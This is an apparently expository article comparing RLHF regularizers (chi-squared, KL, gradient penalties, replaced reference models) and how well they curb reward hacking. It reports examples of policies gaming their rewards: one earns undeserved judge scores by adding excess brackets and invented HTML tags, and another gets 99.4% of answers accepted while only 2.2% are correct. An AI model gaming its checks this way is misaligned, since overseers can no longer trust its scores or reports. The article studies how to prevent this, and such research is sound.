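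Trainers can avoid huge ratios by computing chi-squared at each token and summing the results, as Na and colleagues did for their f-divergence penalties. The sum doesn't measure how much more likely the whole response has become. Suppose a harmful act takes ten tokens, and the reference model continues with the act a quarter of the time at each one. It completes the act in about one in a million responses. A policy that continues 63% of the time at each token completes it in about 1% of responses. The whole-response chi-squared is 132, but the per-token sum is only 2.1. If a single token had decided whether the act happened, both measures would be about 100 for the same increase.

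Limiting the summed per-token chi-squared still gives a weaker guarantee. At each token, chi-squared is at least as large as the KL, and the per-token KLs add up to the KL of the whole response. The limit therefore also bounds reverse KL, and gives the protection against thin-tailed errors that a bound on reverse KL provides. It doesn't cap errors with finite variance, because that cap requires the ratio of the whole response.

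Clipping also changes the penalty's shape. If the trainer clips u at 100 when computing the subtracted amount, the penalty is ordinary chi-squared up to a ratio of 100 and a straight line beyond it, so its slope is bounded, like those of forward KL and Jensen–Shannon. With β = 0.01, no response can lose more than about 2 points of reward, which isn't enough to offset the error when the reward model overrates a response by 10. The cap on reward errors still covers the part of the policy below the clip. Above the clip, the developer needs some other assumption, such as a bound on the errors.

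### Comparing divergences at equal drift

The effect of a given β depends on the penalty and the reward model. If the reward model's scores all double, β has to double to give the same policy.

Comparing penalties at equal β can be misleading, as the three-response example shows. The best policy under reverse KL uses β = 1.35 and has a true reward of 0.178, while chi-squared with the ½ gives 0.167 at the same β. But the reverse KL policy is 0.60 nats from the reference model. Chi-squared reaches that distance at β ≈ 0.205, where its true reward is 0.54.

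A fairer test is to train policies with each divergence at a range of β values and plot true reward against a common measure of drift. Reverse KL is a practical measure because it's the easiest divergence to estimate. Plotting proxy reward against it would favor the KL penalty, since the ideal KL-penalized policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL. The KL penalty has no such built-in advantage on true reward.

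Laidlaw and colleagues instead plotted true reward against β, dividing β by the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference model to remove the reward's arbitrary scale. For chi-squared they tried values from 1 down to 0.01, or down to 0.0001 for the language model, because their theorem puts the coefficient between 0 and 1 in these units. The theorem doesn't cover KL, so they tried a wider range for it. Such a plot shows how much true reward changes with β under each penalty, which matters because a developer usually can't measure true reward while choosing β. Comparing only the best point of each sweep hides this and favors whichever method was tried with more values.

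### How many nats the preference data can support

A developer also has to decide how far the policy may move. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of roughly log(pM) nats, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a typical prompt. A much larger budget would be wasted because of their cap on the gain in true reward. They also prove that a policy can get within a constant factor of that cap.

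The proof picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair once, which takes at most M comparisons and gives the full ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws a random subset of at most e^K relevant responses, where K is the budget in nats, and returns the highest-ranked one. Choosing the best of s responses uses at most log s nats, so the policy stays within budget. If the labels are noisy, the proof ranks responses by the share of comparisons each one won.

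With 300,000 comparisons, the construction ranks only 774 responses. If p = 1, the gain is guaranteed to grow until the budget reaches about 6.7 nats, and the upper bound rules out growth beyond about 13.3. The recommended budget is 12.6 nats. If p = 0.01, the recommended budget drops to 8.0 nats, and growth is guaranteed only up to 2.0. Nobody measures p for a real dataset, and Aouad and colleagues call it a stylized measure of how well comparisons generalize across prompts. The rule is therefore more useful for revising a budget than for setting one. If a budget works well with some number of comparisons, ten times as many would justify about 2.3 more nats.

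Their experiments test a related claim about the height of the peak in true reward. They took 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations and formed 300 separate pairs of responses for each. They increased M by adding prompts rather than comparisons per prompt. Then they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts from the reference model and used each proxy to select among them, either by best-of-n or by reweighting the responses in proportion to exp(r̂/β). Best-of-n with n = 8,192 corresponds to 8.0 nats.

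The main fits relate the highest gold reward to M, but they don't test whether the peak occurs at log(pM) nats. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies and name this as a next step. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a budget taken from best-of-n could be too tight for a trained policy.

### A penalty or an earlier stop

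Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty does anything that early stopping doesn't. They ran reinforcement learning with several penalty coefficients and plotted the scores against KL. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but made no measurable difference to the gold score. Penalized runs ended earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL. On this evidence, β only affects where on that curve a run ends, and a developer could reach the same point by stopping an unpenalized run early. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings.

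Newer experiments are less favorable to that view. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with no penalty, with a KL penalty, and with a penalty on the size of the reward's gradient. The table gives the results on two tasks, AlpacaFarm and GSM8K. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences for its reward model and also judged the final responses against reference answers. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Its reward came from either an exact check of the answer or a small language model judge, and the table shows accuracy on test problems.

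| Task | Model size | Starting model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, exact check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, exact check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
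| GSM8K, model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

On AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues stopped all the runs early based on win rates on training prompts, and the KL penalty still added 4 to 9 points, so it gave a benefit beyond that of early stopping. But they searched over penalty strengths, which gave the penalized method more attempts than the unpenalized one, and the win rates don't measure how far each policy had moved from the reference model.

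Whether the KL penalty helped on GSM8K depended on the reward. When the reward was an exact check, the penalty lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's score by 8 points and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's by almost nothing. The other reward was a score from 1 to 5 from a judge, a separate 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that was given the correct answer. Training the larger policy on the judge's scores without a penalty left it far worse than when it started, and the KL penalty prevented that. The smaller policy, also trained without a penalty, learned to get undeserved high scores by adding excess brackets and invented HTML tags.

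### Penalizing the gradient

The gradient penalty does not involve a reference model. Let J be the expected proxy reward and g its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The trainer maximizes

J − γ‖g‖²,

where γ sets the strength. To avoid computing second derivatives, it calculates g, moves the parameters a small step ε along g, calculates the gradient again on the same responses, and divides the difference between the two gradients by ε. This approximates how g changes in its own direction, and the trainer subtracts a multiple of it from the update. On eight GPUs, the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. The method is therefore cheap, and it avoids keeping a reference model in memory.

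Ackermann and colleagues argue that penalizing the gradient helps because reward hacking often means climbing a narrow peak of the proxy reward. The penalty steers training toward broad, flat maxima, where similar responses rarely get very different proxy scores. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, then every sharp jump in the proxy is an error, and a flat maximum has fewer such errors.

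They prove a lower bound on the reward model's excess error, measured by the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses can differ by at most 0.5, and the proxy scores differ by more than 3. The excess loss is then at least 2(σ(3) − σ(0.5))², or 0.22, times the probability that two sampled responses form such a pair. If a tenth of the pairs are like this, the reward model loses at least 0.022 per comparison. (Guessing at random would lose 0.69.)

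The proof assumes that the policy picks a point in a continuous space, with Gaussian noise of fixed size, and that the proxy reward is smooth. A language model picks discrete tokens, and it's hard to define a distance between responses under which the true reward changes gradually, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that the penalty could favor a maximum that is flat but wrong, and so might even cause reward hacking.

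Moya and colleagues take that second point further. If a check accepts every response, the expected reward is always 1 and its gradient is zero, so the penalty does nothing, however many responses are wrong. More generally, the penalty depends only on the proxy reward, so their argument about swapping hacks and correct responses applies to it as it does to a KL penalty. They add that this doesn't contradict the theorem, which uses stronger assumptions, or the measured improvements, which concern particular tasks.

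Their formulas also show how a fully hacked policy can look flat. In their setup the gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses the check accepts. Their digit-replacement model ended with 99.4% acceptance and 2.2% correctness. At that acceptance rate the factor is 0.006, compared with 0.25 at p = 0.5, so the gradient would be about forty times smaller if nothing else changed. Ackermann and colleagues saw the gradient grow when hacking began in their own runs, which is compatible with this result because a gradient may rise while the policy is discovering an exploit and fade once it uses the exploit all the time.

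In a simulated choice problem with a small neural network as the policy, Moya and colleagues found that hacks became more common under gradient regularization, as they did in ordinary training. Their audit-based correction made hacks rarer. They tested only one artificial task, but their test is independent, while all the favorable tests were run by Ackermann and colleagues. Those favorable tests used models of at most 3 billion parameters, and the AlpacaFarm results depend on a single judge.

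### Moving the reference model

Ackermann and colleagues also tested a KL penalty whose reference model the trainer periodically replaces with the current policy, as in TR-DPO's hard updates. They trained on the Reddit summaries with GRPO and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. The table gives win rates against the reference summaries.

| Model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference replaced |
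|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Replacing the reference model helped GRPO greatly in three of four cases and hardly changed DPO. In theory, replacement only weakens the penalty. Each round multiplies the policy by exp(r̂/β), so after i rounds the ideal policy is the one a fixed reference would give with a coefficient of β/i. But when Ackermann and colleagues trained the smallest Pythia model with many fixed values of β and plotted gold score against KL, none of them matched the run with replacement, so the benefit must come from the path that training takes. They attribute it to the gradient, which spiked after each replacement and shrank once the reward leveled off. The reward model's error on the policy's responses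 shrank along with the gradient.

This is also evidence on early stopping. Changing β moved the policy along a single curve of gold score against KL, as Gao and colleagues had found, but changing the reference model's behavior gave a better curve.

### What large training runs do

By 2025 several developers had dropped the penalty toward a fixed reference model. For tasks with rule-based rewards, Ackermann and colleagues cite the reports on Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo as examples. According to Mistral AI's 2025 report on its reasoning model Magistral, the company removed the penalty because the policy moved far from the reference model whatever β was, and because storing and running a copy of that model took too many computing resources. DeepSeek's 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2 describes using a different penalty strength for each kind of task, with a weak penalty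 or none for mathematics.

Ackermann and colleagues list Moonshot AI's Kimi models among those that kept the penalty to stabilize training. But the Kimi reports describe a penalty on divergence from the model at the start of each training round, not from a fixed reference. This limits how far the policy moves in each round but, by the β/i argument, sets no fixed limit on its total movement.

The results on GSM8K suggest why practice differs by task. When a program can check the answer exactly, a KL penalty mostly slows learning, and the developers who dropped it were using such rewards. Dropping the penalty without a substitute can be harmful when a learned model gives the score, as in RLHF or with a language model as judge.
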